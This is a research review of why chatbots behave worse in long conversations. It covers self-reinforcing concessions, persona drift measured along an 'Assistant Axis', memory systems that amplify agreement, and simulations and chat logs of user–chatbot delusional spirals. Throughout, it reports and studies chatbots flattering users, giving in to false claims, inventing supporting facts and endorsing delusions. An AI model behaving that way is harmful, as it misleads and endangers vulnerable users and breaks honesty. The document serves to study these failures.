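A language model learns to continue text in a way that fits what came before. Developers use this by putting a few sample answers in a prompt for the model to imitate. The model's own earlier replies can also act as samples. Once it has given in to a user, that reply becomes part of the next input and makes the model more likely to give in again.

It is hard to test whether a model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers, because a history with more mistakes is usually also longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of mistakes from the effect of length. The models had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, which almost all of them could do at the first step. The researchers then rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was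 wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at the same turn. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but they also got worse when the history contained apparent mistakes of their own.

Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training for correct results may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the model work on each new turn more independently.

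*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in ordinary chats. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the histories of 150 real conversations and had another model check its 729 replies. About 14% of the replies wrongly carried something over from an earlier one, such as a false fact, unsuitable code or an approach the user had just asked to change. The researchers then took 96 of these cases, replaced every earlier chatbot reply with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 errors disappeared, though in one of the new replies GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier messages.

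This shows that length alone did not produce the errors. But the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a model can't repeat a false fact from an earlier reply that is no longer there. The test also started with cases the model had already got wrong, and it might have answered some of them correctly on a second try even with the original history.

Concessions to a user may spread in the same way as wrong sums or leftover code, but this is still an inference. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), the chatbots' replies kept getting less safe even while the simulated user's messages became safer, which fits this inference. A direct test would take a recorded conversation, change only the reply in which the chatbot first gave in, and compare how the conversation continues with and without the change.

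If concessions do spread this way, chance matters a great deal. Suppose a chatbot gives in at 1% of turns before its first concession and at 20% afterward. Over the next ten turns, a chat with no concessions so far would average about 0.18, and a chat that has already had one would average 2 more.

### Accuracy lost when a task is spread over several turns

The best-known result on long conversations is about accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models tasks such as programming, database queries and school mathematics. Each task was either stated all at once or revealed piece by piece by a simulated user. For example, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

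The models' performance averaged about 90% when they got all the information at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. The average relative loss across models and tasks was 39%. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns rather than from rewording it.

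Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times so they could measure aptitude and unreliability separately. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly how well a model does in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the task, but they did so much less consistently.

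One cause was that models answered too early, guessed the missing details and then relied on those guesses. Restating the whole task in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it scored when given the full task at the start. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, something in the earlier conversation must have caused the remaining gap. Huang and colleagues recovered part of the loss on the mathematics tasks by removing the model's earlier replies, which suggests the same cause as in the running-total experiment.

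Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misread what the user wants rather than lose the ability to do the task. Whatever the cause, performance can drop early in a conversation. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it fell as soon as the task took two turns, and splitting the task into eight pieces instead of two made little further difference.

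Lost accuracy and lost safety are different findings because a reply can have one problem without the other. A chatbot that fails to account for the melting snowballs gives a wrong answer, but nobody is in danger. If it finds a user in a manic episode the cheapest one-way flight for tonight, its answer may be accurate but harmful. Accuracy can even improve while safety gets worse. A model that gets better at inferring what the user wants will do better on Laban's tasks, but it may also become better at giving a user the agreement they are hoping for.

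Some tests measure accuracy but capture something close to sycophancy. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) had a user suggest a wrong answer to a medical question at every turn. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points on three sets of questions because the model gave in to the user. Each suggestion is another chance to give in, so accuracy would fall over the conversation even if the model were equally likely to resist each one.

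### The model drifts from its assistant character

Training on large amounts of text first enables a model to continue the words of many kinds of speakers, from tax advisers to prophets. Further training then makes it play one character by default, a helpful and harmless assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the view that developers never fully defined this character, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. A long conversation could then move the model toward another character.

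Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure this inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. One such list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the researchers looked for the direction in that space that separates the assistant from other characters:

1. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and had the model answer 240 questions in each role. With five system prompts per role, this gave 1,200 replies.
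2. Another model checked which replies really played the role.
3. For each role, they averaged the activations over the remaining replies. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally.
4. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the normal assistant. The result is the Assistant Axis.

The position of a new reply on this axis is its projection:

position = (h · a) / |a|

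Here, h is the reply's average activation and a is the axis. A higher value means that the reply, inside the network, looks more like the normal assistant and less like the other characters. The researchers also looked for the main way the roles differ, without assuming it would involve the assistant. They found nearly the same direction as a in all three models they studied: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

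Next, they had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end in chats about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like chats and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that moved them away included emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its own experience, while practical questions and requests for edits kept them in place. Many of the harmful logs are also therapy-like or about AI itself, with users confiding in the chatbot or coming to believe that it was conscious.

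The model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The data therefore only partly support the idea, implied by the word "drift", that the movement builds up over time. The models may have moved away over 15 turns largely because the users' messages became more intimate or more philosophical. Lu and colleagues note, though, that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far. Sending the same message at turn 2 and at turn 15 would show how much the history adds.

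The movement can also reverse. In one chat, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, it moved back to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

The researchers tested the link with harm by giving the model a role and then asking it a harmful question. The further its first reply was from the assistant end, the more often its second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squared, these correlations mean that position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation, so the particular character matters too. For example, a demon gives more harmful replies than an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

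The experiments also provide some causal evidence. In one simulated chat, Qwen told a user whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The researchers then sent the same user messages again with activation capping, which keeps the activations from moving too far from the assistant end, and Qwen no longer reinforced the delusion. Most of the conversations used simulated users, and the three models tested were open models without reasoning, all well behind the current frontier, so the newest chatbots may not move in the same way.

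### Safety training may use mostly short dialogues

Examples and feedback teach a chatbot to refuse a request or recommend a doctor. If nearly all of these come from conversations of a few messages, the model has to apply what it learned to long conversations, which were rare in its training. Salmani and Lewis write that most safety training uses short, single prompts, and Li and colleagues attribute instruction drift to training on single rounds of conversation. Neither team counted the messages in a commercial chatbot's training data, which would be the most direct evidence.

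The indirect evidence is mixed. *IHBench* (2026) tested how well voice assistants continue a task after an interruption. With each additional user message, the odds of success fell by about 5% on average for open-weight models and by less than 2% for closed ones. The open models' larger drop could be due to training mainly on short recordings, but the open and closed models also differ in size and in how they process speech, and the test could not separate these causes.

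Changing the training is more informative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long stretches of independent work, and that training on this skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures, and its model was carrying out long tasks rather than talking with a distressed user. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models on tasks revealed over several turns. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their performance when given the full task in one message.

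*DIAL* (2026) presents a method for making a model keep to a chosen theme. Adding earlier turns to half of the training examples reduced drift over ten turns. But a variant with the same additional training still lost the theme from the second turn on when the instruction came only at the start. Long training examples can help, but this doesn't prove that a lack of them caused the problem.

Unfamiliar length may not be the main cause, because some long conversations don't make a model worse. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that the effect of length depended on the kind of conversation that came before the question. With one model, misleading conversations reduced accuracy more as they got longer, while another kind changed from harmful to helpful by a length of 21. *AttuneBench* (2026) found no reliable difference in overall scores between emotional conversations of up to 6 turns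 and those of 7 to 11. But it had only 38 of the longer conversations, and even 11 turns is short compared with the chats that ended up in court.

### Cutting and summarizing can remove warning signs

When a product shortens the conversation history, a message containing a warning sign can disappear from the model's input, as in the example of the furniture and the cat. It is unknown how often commercial products lose such a message, or how often the loss leads to a harmful reply.

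Research on shortening the conversation history has mostly looked at the quality of replies. Huang and colleagues replaced each of the chatbot's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, and the new replies were often as good as or better than those based on the full history. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough too. About 36% of the user messages they studied made sense without any history.

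This is a sensible way to save computing power for chats about code, science or homework. But a method that does well on average can still fail in the rare conversation where one early sentence changes the meaning of everything after it. The summaries that worked well also replaced only the chatbot's messages and left the user's messages, where most warning signs would be, complete.

Removing earlier turns can also make a conversation safer. Sinha and colleagues found that it reduced the influence of a model's past mistakes. If a product cuts both a user's warning sign and the chatbot's first concession, the next reply could be worse or better.

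### What each mechanism predicts for one conversation

Suppose a user with bipolar disorder starts a chat by asking the chatbot to recommend calling their doctor if they ever sound manic. At turn 2, the user and the chatbot discuss opening a tea shop. At turn 3, the user mentions having slept three hours in two nights, and the chatbot suggests calling the doctor. This annoys the user, so at turn 4 the chatbot apologizes and writes that this energy may be just what the shop needs. Turns 5 to 8 are about suppliers, opening hours, a logo and a spreadsheet. At turn 9, the user asks whether the chatbot also feels that the shop was meant to be, and it agrees. At turn 10, the user asks for a cheerful message telling friends that the user will put all of their own savings into the lease tomorrow.

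The chatbot writes the message and doesn't mention sleep or the doctor. Each mechanism can explain this, but the change to the conversation that should help depends on which one is responsible.

| Mechanism | Why the reply at turn 10 goes wrong | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Early instructions fade | The request from turn 1 now has little influence | Repeat the request just before turn 10 |
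| The model continues its own replies | The apology at turn 4 serves as an example | Replace the apology with a kind reply that stands by the advice |
| The model drifts from its assistant character | Turn 9 drew it into the role of a soulmate | Remove turn 9, or move the spreadsheet question after it |
| Training dialogues were too short | The conversation is longer than those the model learned from | Shorten the conversation, whatever it is about |
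| The product cut the history | The model received only turns 5 to 10 | Send the missing turns again |

Ten turns stand in for several hundred here, since no current product would need to cut such a short chat.

Each mechanism should also produce a different pattern over time. Fading instructions and unfamiliar length should make replies worse gradually. If the model continues the pattern of its earlier replies, the problem should start at turn 4 and persist through the practical questions. Drift from the assistant character should mostly disappear during turns 5 to 8 and return at turn 9. If the history is cut, replies should change suddenly, as soon as turns 1 and 3 no longer fit in the context window.

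Deleting turns 1 to 4 is an especially useful test because the two explanations predict opposite results. The deletion removes the apology, so the reply should improve if the model was copying its own concession. But it also removes the diagnosis, the lack of sleep and the request to recommend the doctor, so the reply should get worse if the model was still making some use of them. Replacing only the apology with unrelated text of the same length keeps those details in place. An improvement would then suggest that the apology was the cause, since the early request would be just as far away and the conversation just as long.

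Replies vary by chance, so a tester would have to run each version many times. Even then, one mechanism may have set off the other. The request from turn 1 may have lost some of its influence by turn 4, which made the apology more likely, and the apology then influenced everything after it. In that case, changing turn 4 would fix the reply at turn 10, even though the problem began when the turn 1 request lost influence.

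## How user and chatbot reinforce each other over many turns

In a real conversation, the chatbot's replies change what the user believes, which changes what the user writes next. Suppose someone with headaches asks a chatbot, "Could the new antenna next door be the cause?" The chatbot replies that this is a perceptive question and that some people do report such symptoms. The user now finds the idea a little more likely, asks what else to look for, notices two of the symptoms and reports back. The chatbot treats the report as evidence for the idea. By message 300 the user writes something no tester would type into a new chat: "Now that we know what they're doing to us, help me word the warning to the other families."

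*Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), is the psychiatric paper that did most to describe this loop. Two of its authors have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at UK clinics. In their account, people tend to favor information that confirms what they already believe, and chatbots trained on human ratings learn to agree because agreement gets good ratings. A fluent, confident reply then looks like an independent opinion, although it partly reflects the user's own words. The same process can strengthen a belief about the chatbot itself, such as that it understands the user as nobody else does.

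Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be most dangerous for people with certain mental health conditions. People with psychosis often form firm beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then talk less with people who might contradict them.

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to applying it to chatbots because in the classical cases a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues don't claim that chatbots hold beliefs and describe much of their proposal as speculative.

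### How much ten agreements are worth

In an invented example, the user with the headaches starts out giving the antenna theory a 10% chance. The user assumes that the chatbot would agree 90% of the time if the theory were right and, being polite, 60% of the time if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, each agreement multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

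new odds = old odds × 0.9 / 0.6 = old odds × 1.5

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and each agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5. One agreement raises the belief to 14%, and five raise it to 46%. After ten, the odds are 1/9 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.4, or a belief of about 87%.

The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions may be wrong. If the chatbot agrees with whatever the user proposes, both percentages are 100, the ratio is 1, and the belief should stay at 10% however many times the chatbot agrees. The ten replies also aren't independent, because each one becomes part of the input for the next. If the first agreement made the other nine certain, all ten together would justify a belief of only 14%, the same as the first alone.

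A chatbot's agreement can mislead a user even when everything the chatbot says is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people play a game in which they guessed the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. A player who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 becomes more confident but learns nothing, because the new numbers fit both rules.

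In a five-minute game, players tried to find the rule behind number sequences, and GPT-5.1 gave them new sequences over three rounds. With the chatbot's default behavior, 5.9% of players found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When it gave random even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The default chatbot had about the same effect as one that Batista and Griffiths had told to confirm every guess. However, a short number game is very different from a delusion, and more players in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating.

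### A model in which the user reasons perfectly

The calculation with ten agreements leaves out half of the loop, since the user's growing belief doesn't affect the next message. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, add this step. Their simulated user is unsure about a claim that is in fact false. Let b be the user's belief in the claim, starting at 50%. Each round has four steps:

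1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to b. At a belief of 70%, the user speaks in favor of the claim in seven rounds out of ten.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Because the claim is false, each fact has a 40% chance of supporting it and a 60% chance of counting against it.
3. With probability s, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
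4. The user updates b by Bayes' rule:

new b = b × P(reply | claim true) / [b × P(reply | claim true) + (1 − b) × P(reply | claim false)]

A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 after each supporting reply and divides them by 1.5 after each opposing one. A user who starts at 50% therefore passes 99% once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of s from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

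Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot (s = 0). They were significantly more common even at s = 0.1, and at s = 1 half of all users ended up certain of the falsehood. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the agreeing chatbot at every rate above zero, so agreement did harm beyond that of false information alone.

In this model, the chatbot's replies get worse even though the chatbot itself doesn't change (s is the same in round 100 as in round 1). At s = 0.5, 45% of replies support the false claim while the user is undecided, and about 70% do once the user is nearly certain, because the user now voices the claim almost every time. Someone who measured the share of bad replies at each depth would see this rise and might conclude that a safeguard was wearing off. Sending the same user message at round 1 and round 100 would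 reveal no difference.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to forbid the chatbot from making anything up. This reduced the number of spirals, but they still became more common as s rose, because a chatbot can choose which facts to mention. With two facts to choose from, a sycophantic chatbot can find one that supports the false claim 64% of the time, while an impartial chatbot would report one 40% of the time.

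The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. This informed user starts by treating every value of s as equally likely, then estimates s from the replies while also judging the claim. Spirals became much rarer, but when s was between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5 they declined, because so much flattery is easy to detect. When both remedies were combined, the truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that made things up, probably because a biased selection of real facts is harder to notice.

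The remaining risk for an informed user is small in absolute terms. By Bayes' rule, a user who starts at 50% and understands the chatbot's strategy can reach 99% belief in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of s the user considered possible. Chandra and colleagues respond by citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. Real users also don't calculate like this. Allan Brooks, for example, came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but carried on.

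A simulation like this can show that sycophancy is enough to produce a spiral, but not how often it does so in practice. Its numbers are arbitrary, and it doesn't model sleep loss or loneliness. Its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion and is unaffected by its own earlier replies, which seems to be a serious omission, judging by real chat logs.

### Influence in both directions in real chat logs

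*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly users and chatbots influenced each other in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. These appear to be essentially the same logs that Moore and colleagues labeled, so the two papers are not independent evidence. A language model marked each of the 390,447 messages as endorsing a delusion or not. It marked 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing one, almost twice the share of the users' messages.

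The researchers then predicted each mark from the earlier ones. For a chatbot message, in simplified form:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + influence of the user's earlier messages + influence of the chatbot's own earlier messages

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. Each delusional message adds to the influence, which then fades by half over a certain number of the receiving side's turns. A matching equation predicts the user's messages.

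| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until half is gone | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect is almost gone after three turns. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker and fades more slowly. The largest accumulated influence is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which fits the tendency of language models to continue their own replies. A chatbot message has about a 7% baseline chance of endorsing a delusion, and for a quarter of chatbot messages, this self-influence alone was strong enough to raise that chance to at least 36%.

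Mehta and colleagues conclude that companies should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. Their result also suggests that making a chatbot less likely to agree with the user may not be enough once it has already written many delusional messages in the conversation.

To test whether the influence runs both ways, the team removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the equations. The fit became significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). But with so many messages, even a weak link would be statistically significant, and the full version improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by only about 1%, so the strengths of influence in the table are more informative than the p-value.

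These are still correlations in time. If a user becomes manic over the course of an evening, the mania could drive the next ten messages whatever the chatbot replies, and the equations could attribute part of that to the chatbot. The labels may also inflate the short-term influences. The labeling model was also given the preceding messages, so a delusional message could make a harmless one right after it look delusional too. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats the labels as free of error.

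### Simulated conversations

Simulations let researchers change the chatbot's behavior without endangering anyone. Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play both sides in 300 conversations of ten turns. Each conversation began with a user who wasn't invited to a team lunch and suspected this was deliberate. The more paranoid the user's message, the more paranoid the chatbot's next reply (coefficient 0.450), and the chatbot's influence on the simulated user was nearly as strong (0.374). But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to respond in one of six styles, some of which reinforced paranoia, so the result does not show how it behaves by default.

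In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts. One group was based on 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums on subjects such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The comparison group was based on people who wrote about subjects like cooking and engineering. GPT-5-nano imitated each person from five posts and talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two small open models. A classifier scored from 0 to 1 how strongly the simulated user's language resembled delusion-related posts.

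| Chatbot | Average score, first group | Change per turn, first group | Average score, comparison group | Change per turn, comparison group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.37 | −0.013 | 2.06 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.38 | −0.014 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-8B | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.37 | −0.012 | 2.18 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations, and anything above 0.8 usually counts as large. But much of the difference here existed from the start. The researchers chose the first group for its delusion-related writing and trained the classifier on posts from the same forums, so a high d is little evidence of what the chatbot contributed. The changes per turn are more relevant, but the scores can't have risen steadily at that rate, because they would have passed the maximum of 1 before turn 34.

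Better evidence of the chatbot's influence comes from a further condition, in which Shimgekar and colleagues told the chatbot the user's current score at every turn. Its replies became more cautious, and the scores fell over the conversation instead of rising. The simulated users were the same, so the difference came from the chatbot. However, the scores only measure the language one program uses with another, and a real person may keep believing something after they stop writing about it.

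### Whether illness lengthens the chats or the chats worsen the illness

Long conversations with a chatbot could be an early symptom of psychosis or mania, since someone who is becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and look for someone to talk to in the middle of the night. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, raise this possibility about their patient, a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. Over about a year, her chatbot use grew from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night. She came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the replies. Her use increased before the psychosis was recognized, but she was also short of sleep, caring for an often sick toddler, unhappy in her marriage and under pressure at work.

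People in a first psychotic episode often search the web for their delusional ideas early on, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They can now use a chatbot instead. This supports the view that illness leads to chatbot use, but a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can tell users that they have discovered something important.

Hospital records also leave it unclear whether the chatbot or the illness came first. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients at a medical center in Tennessee and found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. It was the first psychotic episode for 17 of them, but 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital, so many may already have been ill. The researchers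 judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3. Doctors record chatbot use only if someone mentions it, so there were probably more cases.

Of the 185 reports of harm in the survey *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 32.4% mentioned an earlier mental illness and 44.9% mentioned a suspected new one. These are the respondents' own impressions, and early psychosis can go unnoticed for months. The review *Characterizing the spiral* concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

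Both directions can operate in the same person. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) distinguish factors that bring on an illness from factors that keep it going, and chatbot use could be either. An illness might explain the first long night of chatting, and the chatbot's replies that night might make the second one longer. Such replies may have helped lengthen conversations in the logs studied by Moore and colleagues, where romantic messages were associated with longer conversations and the chatbot declared affection for all 19 users.

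Surveys at a single point in time can't show whether chatbot use worsens symptoms or worsening symptoms lead to more use. One such survey, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found more depressive symptoms among daily users in a sample of 20,847 people. To learn which comes first, researchers would need to follow people from before they fall ill, collecting dated chat logs and regularly measuring sleep, symptoms and contact with others. They could then check whether a week of unusually heavy use for that person comes before or after their symptoms worsen. Bergson and colleagues also call for prospective studies with chat logs.

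*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots had more social anxiety later. But the statistical model meant to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people failed to produce a result, so the finding may only mean that anxious students rely more on chatbots.

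Even good timing data wouldn't rule out a hidden cause, such as a stressful month that increases both chatting and symptoms. Changes that come from outside the user provide stronger evidence, because a user's illness can't determine when a company releases a more flattering model or extends its memory feature. If a company introduces such a change in some regions first, researchers can compare psychiatric admissions there with those elsewhere.

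A randomized experiment would be better still. Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical, but a company could randomly give some users a less sycophantic version or earlier suggestions to take a break. If illness alone drives the long conversations, the users given these changes should fall ill as often as everyone else. The experiment would have to measure sleep, symptoms or hospital admissions, because users of a more skeptical chatbot might stop telling it what they believe.

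## How stored memory and custom instructions change replies

The loop between user and chatbot can continue after a conversation ends if the product saves text from that conversation and includes it in the model's input at the start of a later one.

In an invented example, a user writes, "My sister is putting something in my food, I can taste it." The chatbot replies that it can't know whether this is true, that illness and medication can change how food tastes, and that a doctor could look into it. Two weeks later the user opens a new chat and asks, "How do I tell my family I'm not coming on Sunday?"

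Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the steps that connect two such chats. In the notation of the earlier formula, they are:

1. stored memories = Extract(past chats)
2. M = Retrieve(x, stored memories)
3. reply = Generate(S, M, C, H, x)

In the extraction step, a language model reads the old chat and writes short notes. It might write "The user's sister tampers with their food", or "The user believes their sister tampers with their food", or "The user noticed a change in taste; the assistant suggested a doctor". The first version states a suspicion as fact. In the retrieval step, the product searches for notes related to the new message, and the word "family" in that message may be enough to retrieve the note about the sister. The model then receives the note without the conversation it came from.

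With the first version of the note, the model might help the user write a message about staying away from a dangerous sister, while with the third it might ask whether the user ever saw the doctor. The model may give the bad reply because it treats the note as fact, even if it isn't flattering the user. The product can then extract new memories from the second chat, in which the chatbot itself has said the sister is guilty.

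### How a correction gets lost

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, used 598 questions about science, medicine and morality to test how earlier chats and stored memories affect a model's answers. For each question, one language model played a user with a plausible misconception and another played the assistant, with up to four messages each. Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can add to chatbots, then extracted memories from the chat. The tested model then answered the original question with no context, with the whole earlier chat, or with only the memories.

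The researchers looked at questions that the model had answered correctly without context, and counted how often it now chose the user's wrong option:

sycophancy = P(user's wrong option | correct answer without context)

| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
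| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 memories (47 tokens), but these had a much larger effect than the complete conversation. The memories mostly left out what the assistant had said, and Mem0's rate was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). Zep's memories seem to keep more of what the assistant wrote, and with Zep, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

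It helped much more if the user accepted the criticism. Mem0's rate then fell from 42.1% to 6.9%, because the retraction was in the user's own messages. But a person with a firm delusion is unlikely to retract it.

Mem0's notes increased sycophancy mostly because of what they left out, not because they were short. When Bensal and colleagues replaced them with a prose summary about as short as typical memories, but covering both sides of the conversation, the sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. The prompt used to present the text also mattered. With the full chat, sycophancy was 12.6% under a minimal prompt and 21.4% under the prompt the researchers used for memories.

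The gap between moral and scientific questions may exist because a moral norm looks like a personal value that the user wants the chatbot to respect, while a false claim about chemistry is just wrong. Most people agreed on the answers to the moral questions, but a model that switched its answer may have been applying the user's values rather than accepting a falsehood.

Accurate memories influenced the models just as strongly. When the user had been right and the model wrong at first, stored memories led the model to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of cases on the moral questions, depending on the study condition. But the conversations were synthetic and short, and the results don't show how often the memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini loses a correction.

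A false memory can also change answers about plain facts. Xiang and colleagues asked models neutral questions, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, with and without a remembered remark pointing to the wrong answer (for instance, that the user's school had taught it). With the memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the rate of answers that followed the false claim rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. Because the questions were neutral, someone reading only the new chat would find nothing to explain the error.

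### Profiles built from two weeks of real chats

In a study by Jain and colleagues, 38 students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would. The researchers then took ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, all of which the community had blamed on the poster. In one, a guest brings meat or dairy dishes to a vegan friend's dinner. The researchers had five models advise the poster and counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the poster had done something wrong.

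The models gave this advice with no context, with the student's real chat history, or with a user profile. A language model made the profile by processing the history 5,000 tokens at a time and updating a description of the student's personality, which could be at most 20 sentences long.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with own chat history | Change with user profile |
|---|---|---|---|
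| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Jain and colleagues write these changes with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. They come from a regression that, in simplified form, is:

y = β₁ × context + adjustments for the user + effect of the scenario + error

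Since y is 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 otherwise, β₁ is a change in the probability of sycophancy. For Gemini, an increase of 45 percentage points raises that probability from 30% to about 75%. A relative increase of 45% would raise it only to about 44%.

Strictly speaking, β₁ describes participants who were neither men nor liberals (eight of the 38), for whom the adjustments for gender and politics are zero. The adjustments for the other groups were not statistically significant, so the numbers are a reasonable rough guide to the whole sample, though they aren't raw averages.

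In three models, a 20-sentence profile had a far larger effect than the chats it summarized. But the profile came with a prompt that told the model to use the person's traits in its reply, so either the profile or the prompt could have caused the difference. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize matters more than the user's history. Giving the model the same instruction with another student's profile would have tested this.

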